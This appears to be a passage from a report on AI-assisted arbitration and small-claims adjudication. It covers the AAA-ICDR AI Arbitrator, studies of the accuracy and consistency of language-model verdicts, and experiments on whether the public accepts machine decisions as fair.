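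In a February 2026 presentation to UNCITRAL, the United Nations trade law body, the association's technology chief, Diana Didia, described a set of agents that each handle one task. The slides, AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), separate work for language models, such as interpretation and drafting, from fixed steps that can be run with conventional rules. This division is sensible, since a language model should not calculate the deadline for the owner's reply.

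According to the same slides, the association tested the system on completed cases before launch, and the standard was parity with humans rather than perfection. The slides include no accuracy figures and do not define parity. It might mean that the model picks the same winner as the original arbitrator, awards a similar sum, or gives reasons that experts rate as equally good. In the café case, a draft of $10,600 would meet the first definition and might meet the second. The result would mean little if the test cases had been among the 1,500 awards used to build the system.

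The awards are confidential, which protects the parties but prevents outsiders from checking them. Best Lawyers, a legal publisher, ran a practitioner's perspective that asked which cases they were and who won. If tilers with unpaid invoices won most of them, the model may have learned to treat an invoice as probably valid. That might be a fair starting point, since most invoices probably are, but this owner has photographs of loose tiles. The association could answer much of the question without naming anyone by publishing how often claimants won in the training set and how often they win in the drafts. It would be even more useful to publish how often arbitrators change the drafts, and by how much. The association does not seem to have published any of these figures.

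### Time and money

The association projects that a typical low-value case will reach an award in 30 to 45 days, compared with 60 to 75 days under its ordinary documents-only procedure, according to the law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). The association also projects that cases will be resolved 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. The two time projections don't fit together well. Even a 45-day AI case is 25% faster than a 60-day ordinary one, and the midpoints of the two ranges differ by 44%.

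The deadlines in the rules allow for much more than the projected 30 to 45 days. If the tiler and the owner use all the time allowed, the claim, the three submissions and the award take 45 business days, or nine weeks. A counterclaim adds two more weeks. These totals exclude the stage for commenting on summaries and the extra five business days that each party can request for each submission. So an award within 30 days requires both sides to file well before their deadlines. Since July, the platform has helped by moving up each due date when the previous stage finishes early. But most of the waiting is for the parties to write and upload material, and a faster drafter doesn't shorten that.

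The projected savings come from the provider, and little evidence supports them. The association's current page attributes them to "early results", but it gave nearly the same percentages in October 2025, before the launch, when it attributed them to "early testing".

The fee is $2,500 per claim, which pays both the association and the arbitrator. If the 35–45% saving refers to this fee alone, the ordinary procedure would cost about $3,800 to $4,500. The saving matters for an $18,000 invoice, where the fee is 14% of the sum at stake and the award can make the loser pay it. For the £400 table, the fee would be several times the table's price. The AI Arbitrator therefore makes moderately small business disputes cheaper to decide, but it is still too expensive for the consumer disputes that most need a cheap decision.

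The fee also limits the human arbitrator's time. Half of it would buy about three hours at $400 an hour, which is enough to read a thin file properly and write a short award, but not enough for a thick file. The arbitrator would be most tempted to rely on a model's summary instead of reading when the file is thick, which is also when the summary is more likely to have left something out.

### No award by March, wider scope by December

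The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026) reported that the AI Arbitrator had issued no awards as of March, four months after its launch, partly because both sides must consent to its use. That consent is hard to get. The café owner, for example, is holding the $18,000 and gains by refusing a cheaper, quicker process if it makes the tiler more likely to pursue the claim. Both would have found it easier to agree before the floor was laid, when neither knew who would be claiming.

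No later report of a first award seems to have appeared. The July release notes mention duplicate emails after a final award and wrong party names in award documents, but the association could have found both faults in test cases. The best-documented system for drafting awards has been available for a year and has a full set of rules and several industry prizes, but there is still no public decision to examine.

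The association has widened the service all the same. In March and May it covered only construction. In July it was limited to claims for money, and the platform could not issue binding awards in California. By December 2026 it also took commercial cases, still with two parties and documents only, so the café's supplier could now use it over an unpaid coffee order. The expansion came before the evidence to support it. According to the earlier Law360 article, similar tools would be hard to build for other fields because large sets of past cases decided only on documents are unusual. The association has not given a figure for commercial awards comparable with its 1,500 construction ones.

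Didia's slides also list possible future uses, such as AI that suggests outcomes to a tribunal and, as an open question, AI that serves as a formal member of one. Whether American arbitration law would allow a machine to decide a case alone is a separate question of authority.

### A verdict for one side only

In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a second service, the Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning to documents-only construction disputes. One party uploads its material and receives a simulated decision, without the other side's participation or review by a human arbitrator. The decision is not binding. The service is not adjudication by the definition used here, although software alone produces the simulated verdict.

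The simulator resembles the courthouse terminals in China that estimate a claimant's chances, and it has a similar weakness: its forecast depends on what the user uploads. If the tiler uploads the contract and the invoice but not the owner's photographs, the simulator may award the full $18,000. The owner then offers $13,000 to settle, and the tiler, expecting $18,000, refuses. In the real arbitration the tiler wins the correct $12,500, less the $2,500 fee unless the owner has to pay it. A tiler who also uploaded the owner's emails and the repair quote would get a much better forecast. The association presents the tool as a way to plan and prepare for settlement, and Quinn Emanuel reports that the association hopes a trial run will make parties less wary of the AI Arbitrator itself.

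Arbitrators can also use a language model on their own, without an institution's rules or the association's staged checks. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no glaring mistake such as an invented citation. On the association's platform, the parties at least know that a model wrote the first draft, but they cannot tell how much of it the arbitrator kept.

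## How accurate and consistent machine verdicts are

A human arbitrator may keep most of a model's draft, so the parties have good reason to ask how often such drafts are right. The American Arbitration Association tested its drafting tool for parity with humans but did not define parity. Researchers elsewhere have published results on disputes ranging from a $60 card charge to a war crimes appeal. Those results depend on what counts as a right answer, and the people who decide disputes often disagree about that.

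### What to compare a verdict with

*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) describes an Indian truck owner who took out insurance on 19 December 2002 and reported the truck stolen four days later. The insurer said the truck had been stolen on 18 December, the day before the cover began. A district consumer commission referred the owner to the civil courts. The state commission ordered the insurer to pay with 10% interest, and the national commission upheld that order. A program that ordered payment would agree with the state and national commissions but not with the district commission, so its measured agreement with human decisions would depend on which commission a researcher used for the comparison.

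Later events can show whether some decisions were right. A New York judge who sets bail has to predict whether the defendant will return to court, and the court soon finds out. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) discusses a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used such records to estimate that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. Small disputes seldom allow such a test. If the customer and the joiner give opposite accounts of a phone call, later events are unlikely to reveal who told the truth. Researchers therefore rely on four imperfect measures.

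*Agreement with human decisions* is the share of cases in which the machine finds for the same side as a human judge, arbitrator or jury. Researchers often call this accuracy, although a program that copied every human mistake would score 100%. Close cases limit how much agreement to expect, because a second human panel might also decide differently. Suppose a panel of 17 volunteers on the Chinese marketplace votes 11 to 6 for the buyer, and that split reflects opinion among all the volunteers. A new panel would find for the seller about one time in ten. If the vote were 9 to 8, a new panel would do so about four times in ten.

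*Agreement between models* is the share of cases in which two models find for the same side. It shows how much the choice of model matters, but models that agree can still differ from the human decider. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, acting as jurors, unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery. The mock trial was based on a real case in which the judge had convicted.

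*Stability* means reaching the same verdict when the same case is run again, or when someone rewords it without changing any fact that matters. It can be measured without agreeing on the right verdict. If a program finds for the customer on one run and for the joiner on the next, using the same file, one of the two verdicts must be wrong.

*Tilt* is the tendency of errors to favour one side. Suppose two programs each decide 100 card disputes worth $60 each and get six wrong, so both are 94% accurate. One program errs three times in favour of each side, so the company gains nothing overall. The other errs in the company's favour all six times, which costs customers $360. Measuring tilt directly requires knowing the right answers, so researchers can usually show only that one decider favours a side more than another does.

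### Ninety-nine disputes at a crypto exchange

The test closest to everyday consumer disputes uses cases from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Lemon sends some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, whose randomly drawn jurors vote on them. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* how they gave 99 of these cases to language models, with the same instructions and decision rules that the jurors had received.

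ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, more than four times as many. Ast, George and Dean say Claude's total was closer to the jurors', but they don't give the jurors' figure.

They then ran the 99 cases through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88. Of the 11 verdicts that changed, ten moved from the customer to Lemon and one moved the other way, raising Lemon's win rate from 86% to 95%. Some verdicts might have changed even if the same version had decided the cases twice, but random changes should go in either direction equally often. A split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur by chance only about once in 85 tries.

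The models' written reasons suggest that Opus 4.8 applied a stricter *burden of proof*, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It required customers to prove their claims from the documents submitted, and it read ambiguous contract terms in Lemon's favour.

A customer disputed a charge of about $60 from an online processor on a Lemon card that had not been used since 2022. Lemon produced no authentication evidence linking the payment to the customer. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong initial case of fraud and found for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. Because the processor was legitimate, it judged a data breach at another company more likely than a failure by Lemon.

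Lawyers could defend either approach in the abstract, but the stricter one fits this dispute badly. A customer can hardly prove that they did not make a payment, whereas the card issuer should have records of how it was authorised. For that reason, European Union payment law makes the provider prove that a disputed payment was authenticated. The data-breach explanation does not help Lemon much either, because a customer whose card details leaked elsewhere still did not authorise the charge. The decision rules evidently let two versions of one model put the burden of proof on different sides, so the simplest remedy is to write down who has to prove what.

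The experimenters have a commercial interest in the result. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. Kleros supplies Lemon's juries and advertises this to other companies with the claim "90% User Retention". The article recommends large panels of models over a single model, and Kleros sells panels. The experimenters have published their data, however, so anyone can check the counts.

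The human benchmark is also open to doubt, because Kleros rewards jurors for voting with the majority. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) adds that people often disagree about what is fair, so jurors may have no shared idea of fairness to settle on. Opus 4.7 was therefore not necessarily more accurate just because it was closer to the jurors.

### Why 89% agreement says little

The two Claude versions agreed on 88 of 99 cases (89%). The totals that Ast, George and Dean report are enough to reconstruct the full pattern.

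| | Opus 4.8 for the consumer | Opus 4.8 for Lemon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 for the consumer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7 for Lemon | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

A program that always ruled for Lemon would have agreed with Opus 4.8 on 94 cases, more than Opus 4.7 did. When one side nearly always wins, two deciders will agree most of the time even if they pick quite different exceptions.

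*Cohen's kappa*, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, if each decider kept its overall win rates but spread its verdicts over the cases at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 agreed in 88 of 99 cases, or 0.889. Opus 4.7 found for Lemon in 85 cases and Opus 4.8 in 94, so by chance both would do so in 85/99 × 94/99 = 0.815 of cases. Both would find for the consumer by chance in 14/99 × 5/99 = 0.007, which brings the expected agreement to 0.822. Kappa is therefore (0.889 − 0.822) / (1 − 0.822), or about 0.37, meaning the two versions achieved only 37% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

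With so few consumer wins, the kappa estimate is rough, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0.03 to 0.72. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one outcome dominates. The counts in the table are more useful to a customer. At least one version found for the consumer in 15 cases, and both did in only four of them.

The marketplace disputes that Sun and colleagues collected need the same correction, since the best single model barely beat always choosing the seller. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the human majority in 59% of the test cases and GPT-5.2 in only 48%. Models that saw the photographs and videos averaged 53%, while those that read only text averaged 56%. Adding the platform's rules to the prompt raised one model's score from 54% to 59%, which supports the case for spelling out rules such as the burden of proof. In one group of close disputes, which the volunteers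 had decided by 11 votes to 6, the simulated jury's first vote matched theirs only 37% of the time, and discussion raised that figure by nine points.

### Language models and federal judges on the same cases

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, have twice given language models the materials from earlier experiments on judges. In the first of those experiments, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal by a military chief convicted of aiding war crimes. They varied whether the defendant seemed remorseful or contemptuous, which should have had no bearing on the legal question, and whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

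Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions of the case. When the earlier ruling supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while 40% of the judges did. Law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested separately, behaved much like GPT-4o. In 12 of 14 reruns with other models and settings, the results were closer to the students' results than to the judges'.

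The second experiment used a road accident because few judges ever see a war crimes appeal. The judges had to choose between Kansas law, which then capped damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which would give the injured passenger the full $750,000. Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where a firm rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where a looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

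The experimenters also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times, for 200 runs in all, and repeated the experiment with seven other models.

| Decider | Verdicts that followed the law as the experimenters read it |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
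| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A score of 50% can result from very different behaviour. GPT-4.1 was completely consistent, following the South Dakota standard every time and getting every Wyoming case wrong, probably because it chose the state where both parties lived regardless of the governing law.

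The judges' 52% may understate their accuracy. Only 31% of them applied the cap, although the experimenters' reading of the law called for it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. They also doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer, in which case some of the supposed errors were legitimate uses of discretion. Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for discretion. The judges followed it about 77% of the time, averaged over the four Wyoming versions, so roughly a quarter of their verdicts there still look wrong. But only about eight judges saw each version, and they had 50 minutes each and no clerks.

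GPT-5's perfect score is strong evidence that recent models can find and apply a legal rule in a long case file. It is little evidence that they can decide what happened, because a court had already settled the facts of the accident. Most disputes over a missing table or a card charge depend on what happened and who must prove it, and the two versions of Claude differed on those questions.

Lawyers have long argued about whether judges should follow rules so strictly. In the April 2026 lecture covered by University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students are equally strict and asked whether anyone would want them as judges. The objection is weaker for a £400 claim than for a damages cap, since a customer and a joiner mostly need a predictable answer. Posner and Saran can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that only require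 applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges.

Thorough reasons give an arbitrator little evidence that a model's draft verdict is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), human annotators scored 60 model-written analyses of European human rights cases. An analysis's thoroughness had almost no relation to whether the model's prediction matched the court's decision (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 would be perfect).

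### Running or wording the same case again

Hard legal questions have produced the most unstable verdicts. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They had a model condense each case into five paragraphs that gave both sides' best arguments, then asked three leading models of 2024 who should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with settings chosen to minimize randomness.

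Claude 3.5 changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. The models' answers matched the real court's only 46% to 54% of the time but matched each other's 70% to 79% of the time, perhaps because the models were trained on similar texts or because the summaries favored one side.

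Those models are old, and a two-to-one appeal is harder than a dispute over a parcel. Two tests from 2026 still found inconsistent verdicts, although both had models compare chatbot answers instead of legal cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the pairs, and on the rest, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared two almost evenly matched contestants, and 21.2% of the outcomes changed on an identical rerun.

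The overall winner in the Gemini test never changed, although individual verdicts did. Similarly, a dispute forum could report the same customer win rate every year even if one customer's result depended on which run the software happened to use.

Changing irrelevant details can also change the result. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models by having them predict sentences in Chinese criminal cases and altering one detail at a time, such as the defendant's gender. On average, each change altered 13% to 14% of the predicted sentences. The paper distinguishes this *inconsistency* from *bias*, a systematic push towards longer or shorter sentences, and from *imbalanced inaccuracy*, larger errors for some groups than for others. Each model showed statistically significant bias on 27 to 30 of the 65 details tested, while chance alone would produce about three.

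The role a model is told to play can also affect its answers. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war crimes ruling as a legal scholar, the defendant's character began to influence its answers, although telling it directly to consider sympathy had not had that effect. In the accident case, changing the instructions did not alter any of GPT-5's verdicts. In a real dispute, the parties write much of what the model reads, and they can word their submissions to sway it.

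### The human baseline

People are inconsistent too, as the truck owner's three commissions and the divided appeal judges show. In the war crimes experiment, three of the 31 judges gave reasons that contradicted their own verdicts, which GPT-4o never did. Virginia's highest court removed Judge James Shull for deciding a child custody question by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare his case with the element of chance in a model's answers. Researchers can't easily measure how consistent one judge is, because the judge would remember the case the second time. They give the same case to different judges instead, so the human figures mix personal inconsistency with honest disagreement about the law.

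On the accident case, recent models were far more consistent than the judges, but a model's errors can affect more people. If one judge adopts a stricter burden of proof, only that judge's cases are affected, and a colleague may do the opposite. A software update applies to every case at once. Of the 14 Lemon customers who won under Opus 4.7, ten would have lost under Opus 4.8. If Lemon chose the model, it would have an obvious reason to prefer the newer version, and customers would be unlikely to notice the change unless someone disclosed it.

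Ast, George and Dean propose that several models vote on each case so that their leanings cancel out. Condorcet made the same argument for human juries, and it works only if the models lean different ways. In the Lemon test, a majority vote of ChatGPT 5.5 and the two Claude versions would have found for the consumer in between four and seven of the 99 cases. That is fewer than Opus 4.7 alone, and further from the jurors' total if that total was near Claude's 14.

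Disagreement between runs or models may be more useful as a warning. Unstable verdicts tend to cluster in close cases, so a forum could run each dispute several times and refer any with changing verdicts to a person. Posner wants a human to decide such cases for a different reason: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Comparing the two Claude versions would have sent 11 of Lemon's 99 disputes to a person, which seems manageable. It would not have sent any of the 84 in which both versions found for Lemon, even if both were wrong.

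## Whether people accept machine verdicts as fair

A customer who loses a card dispute decided by a language model sees the result and perhaps a sentence or two of reasons, but not the model's error rate or its other decisions. Whether the result seems fair then depends on what the customer believes about the process. Researchers have studied those beliefs mostly through *vignette experiments*, in which participants read a short account of a dispute or an official decision. The researchers randomly vary one detail, such as whether a person or a program decides, and compare participants' average ratings. Because participants are assigned to versions at random, a clear difference in ratings can be attributed to that detail. These experiments measure accepted legitimacy, mostly among people with no stake in the outcome.

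### A smudge on a camera lens

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran the study closest to small disputes, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In September 2020 they recruited 1,710 people to match the US population on age, gender, race and politics. Each person read one of three stories about a man called John Smith, who always lost. In the first, he asks an arbitrator to refund a $2,500 camera because he thinks the lens arrived smudged. In the second, he asks for bail on a drugs charge. In the third, he receives the longest possible sentence for a bank robbery in which a frightened teller died of a heart attack.

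In each story, a human or an algorithm made the decision, with or without a hearing, and an outsider either could or could not follow the reasoning. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. The table gives the average rating for each story, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Story | Human decider | Algorithm | Gap (before rounding) |
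|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund, private arbitration | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentence for manslaughter | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The evidence on the refund is limited because only about a third of the participants read that story. The 95% range for its gap is about 0.01 to 0.70, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice the estimate.

The ratings differ more between stories than between deciders. Participants rated a human arbitrator deciding on a refund as less fair than an algorithm deciding on prison. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court, and the store's terms had left John no other option. The stories also differ in their subject and stakes, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, acceptance of a company's human arbitrators is already low, and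 replacing them with software would not reduce it much.

A repeat of the experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. Participants who read about a human judge gave ratings 0.58 points higher on average than those who read about an algorithm, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was real but modest. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the human judge would give the higher rating about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the decider made no difference.

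### A hearing before a computer

In the 2021 experiment, a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points and understandable reasoning raised it by 0.30. In the stories with a hearing before an algorithm, a character named John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and readers learn that the algorithm can assess his credibility and emotions. In those with understandable reasoning, the decision-maker follows a flowchart that anyone could replay to see how much each factor counted.

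Together these gains almost exactly cancel the 0.58-point gap. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this *algorithmic offsetting*, and found no significant difference between an algorithm that offered both and a human who offered neither. That comparison is reasonable for a marketplace, where a staff member works through a file alone, but not for a county court, where the customer and the joiner would get a hearing before a judge who gives reasons.

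They also conclude that a hearing helps an algorithm about as much as it helps a human, since the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. But the algorithm gained less both times. A hearing added 0.47 points for a human and 0.13 for an algorithm in 2020, then 0.36 and 0.23 in 2021. When the two experiments are combined, weighted by their precision, the algorithm's gain is about 0.17 points smaller, a difference on the borderline of significance. People evidently see some value in speaking to a machine, but they may see less than in speaking to a human.

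The 2021 participants also estimated how often the decider was right, and rated whether it had considered all the facts, whether it had understood John, and whether he would feel he had had his say. The researchers estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the fairness gap, thoroughness 27%, understanding 12% and voice 2%. If people mainly doubt that the machine gets the answer right, evidence of its accuracy should persuade them.

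Two things weaken that conclusion. The story described the judges and the algorithm in the same words, as predicting "to a very high degree of accuracy", yet participants still doubted the algorithm more. The estimates also account for participants' existing trust in legal authorities, but they are valid only if nothing else affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who simply dislikes the idea of a machine judge may rate it lower on both accuracy and fairness.

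Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia wrote that Estonia "is piloting AI adjudication of some small claims", citing the Wired article, although the Estonian justice ministry had denied this earlier the same year. The paper's results do not depend on the claim, but the error shows how widely the story had spread.

### A divorce that nobody contests

Distrust of machine judges also appears in uncontested cases. Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, recruited 608 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. The case was either simple or had technical complications, such as a mortgage and unequal shares of the property, or emotional ones, such as the spouse's mental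 health problems.

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, participants rated a judge's fairness, trustworthiness, predictability and freedom from bias, and the researchers combined these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 9. The human judge averaged 6.64 and the algorithm 5.71. A further experiment brought the total to 1,822 people, and the paper's pooled analysis covers 3,039. Trust in the algorithm was lowest in emotionally complicated cases, which suggests that people would resist a machine verdict less over a missing parcel than over a family dispute.

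Participants recognised that the algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they were still less willing to go to court if it would decide their case. This seems to weaken the argument that automation widens access to justice, because a cheap verdict does not help people who will not seek one. However, a couple cannot divorce without an official decision, whereas a customer with a £400 grievance usually gives up. Many small claimants therefore face a choice between a machine's verdict and none at all, which the experiment did not test.

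People may be less resistant to software that only helps the parties agree. Yalcin and colleagues cite Ayelet Sela's research on online dispute resolution, which found that people thought the process fair when software acted as a mediator but unfair when it acted as an arbitrator.

### Good reasons and empty ones

People's fairness ratings depend heavily on whether the decision comes with an explanation. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this on 4,250 people in Germany, chosen to match the population's age, gender and education. Each participant read about public bodies refusing three people: an Afghan asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual nursery place for her daughter, and a graduate who wanted to study for a master's in psychology.

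The notices either carried a human signature or stated that the decision was fully automated. They also varied in the reasons they gave. Participants rated the fairness of the result and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised that average, across all three refusals, compared with a notice that gave no reason.

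| Kind of reason | In the nursery case | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The decision followed the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity, closeness to home and starting date | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule plus cause | The nurseries you chose are full | 0.82 | 1.22 |
| Rule plus what would have changed the result | You could have had a place further from home | 0.74 | 1.10 |

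Without reasons, the human decision scored 0.58 points higher than the automated one. With reasons specific to the applicant, the gap shrank to about 0.2 points. An automated refusal with an explanation of the cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human refusal without one. Writing better decision letters may therefore improve a forum's reputation more than hiring more staff.

The empty reason is worrying because it gives the mother no information about her daughter's place, since a public body is supposed to follow the regulations anyway, yet it raised the rating for human decisions by nearly half as much as the real explanation did. In the university case, it did as well as a personal explanation when a human had decided. A marketplace could add a line such as "we decided your case under our guarantee policy" to every refusal at no cost, and some losing customers would probably think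 better of the process.

The explanations in the experiment were also true and simple, since a nursery either has a place or does not. If the courier had left the customer's table with a stranger three doors away, a refusal on the grounds that the courier recorded delivery at the customer's postcode at 14:12 would be specific and sound well founded, but it would be wrong. Henning and Langenbach leave open how well reasons would work in more contested decisions, which include most disputes that need a decider.

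### A person with the final say

The middle degree of automation, in which software drafts or recommends and a person decides, seems to solve the acceptance problem. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) compared four ways of making government decisions about policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. An official decided alone, used an algorithm's prediction as extra information, or usually followed the prediction, or else the algorithm decided by itself. Participants rated the procedures without knowing the result of any case. They rated the official who used the prediction as extra information highest and the algorithm alone lowest. Their ratings differed little between the official who decided alone and the one who usually followed the prediction.

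Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, extended this question to courts and arbitration. In two experiments, a total of 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. The researchers also varied the human's effort. The review was either thorough or brief, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary of a seminar on the study (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2026).

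Participants again thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. The mixed procedure removed that gap completely, even when the human's review was minimal.

A smaller experiment points the same way but adds little evidence. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, showed 264 people a legal decision and varied whether they attributed it to a human, an AI or both together. People rated the AI's decision lower on procedural fairness and on *interactional fairness*, or how respectfully the decider treats the parties. They rated the joint decision much like the human one. But if the researchers split the sample evenly, each group had only 88 people, and an experiment of that size would miss a gap as large as the one in the 2021 bail study more than four times in ten. The similar ratings for human and joint decisions are therefore weak evidence that people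 see them as equally fair.

### Human-washing

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that if a brief human review reassures people as much as a thorough one, as their result suggests, an organisation could win acceptance for a flawed process by adding a token human check. They call this *human-washing*.

Suppose a marketplace's program decides 1,000 disputes and gets 60 wrong. At £15 an hour, having a person review each file for 30 seconds costs about £125 in total and catches three of the errors, leaving 57 customers or sellers with a wrong verdict. Spending 20 minutes on each file costs £5,000 and catches 40, leaving 20. If both reviews earn the same fairness ratings, the extra £4,875 doesn't increase public acceptance, and the marketplace needs some other reason to pay for the careful review, such as a regulator's or court's requirement or its managers' conscience.

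Human-washing can work even if the marketplace doesn't lie, since the participants who accepted the brief review had read that it was brief. Requiring forums to disclose how long their reviewers spend on each case would help experts and journalists, but this result gives little reason to expect it to change the parties' opinions.

In the earlier experiment by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, participants rated an official who treated the algorithm as one source of information above one who mostly followed it. People may therefore care more about how closely a human reviews the algorithm's decision than the 2026 study suggests. But the earlier participants rated a general procedure in government departments, whereas the 2026 study concerned judges and arbitrators. People may assume that a judge who takes a brief look knows what to look for. An experiment that told participants how many errors each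 kind of review catches would help to settle this.

The finding bears directly on the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator and on Chinese judges who use drafting software. In both cases, a person signs the result, but the parties' acceptance of it is not evidence that the person read the file.

### Who is reassured, and by whom

In the 2026 study, the mixed procedure with a human reviewer closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

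The researchers have described the results by race differently as the study has grown. In a September 2025 summary from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE 2025), based on about 4,800 observations, the gap between human and machine was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones. In the Hong Kong summary of March 2026, Black participants rated the mixed courts as less fair than White participants did. These results are compatible, because people who have less faith in human judges see less difference between a human and a machine and are less reassured by a human signature. Still, researchers who compare many groups will find some differences by chance, so the result for Black liberals is less certain than the overall one.

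Other research supports this explanation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng. They found that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach summarise an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had few Black officers. Some people Chen and Li interviewed in China also preferred a machine because they thought it was impartial.

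Perceived fairness also depends on the task. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees thought algorithmic decisions fairer for simple tasks and human decisions fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify. Checking whether a parcel arrived by the deadline is simpler than judging whether a joiner's excuse is honest, which may explain why shoppers tolerate automatic refunds while the idea of a robot judge alarms people.

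People can also choose a decision-maker whose decisions they later like less. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), an online experiment about dividing money between people, over 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to make the decision, though not because they feared human bias. They still rated human decisions more favourably. The parties' willingness to opt in to the AI Arbitrator is therefore a poor guide to how they will feel about the award.

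The ratings in that experiment depended mainly on participants' own material interests and their ideas of a fair division. This is hard to see in the vignette studies by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia and by Henning and Langenbach, because the person in the story always lost. Studying losers makes sense, since winners rarely need persuading, but it leaves out the comparison between winners and losers, which matters most in real disputes. In the British survey of consumers, court users who won were far more likely than the rest to call the process fair. If losing affects ratings that strongly, a forum could raise its average rating by letting customers win more often, at the sellers' expense.

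### What users of an online tribunal report

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal regularly surveys the parties to its disputes. *Case study on British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2022), by the Dutch access-to-justice organisation HiiL, reports that in 2021, 91% of respondents felt the tribunal had treated them fairly throughout, 84% felt it had handled the dispute in good time, and 80% felt its online services were not difficult to use.

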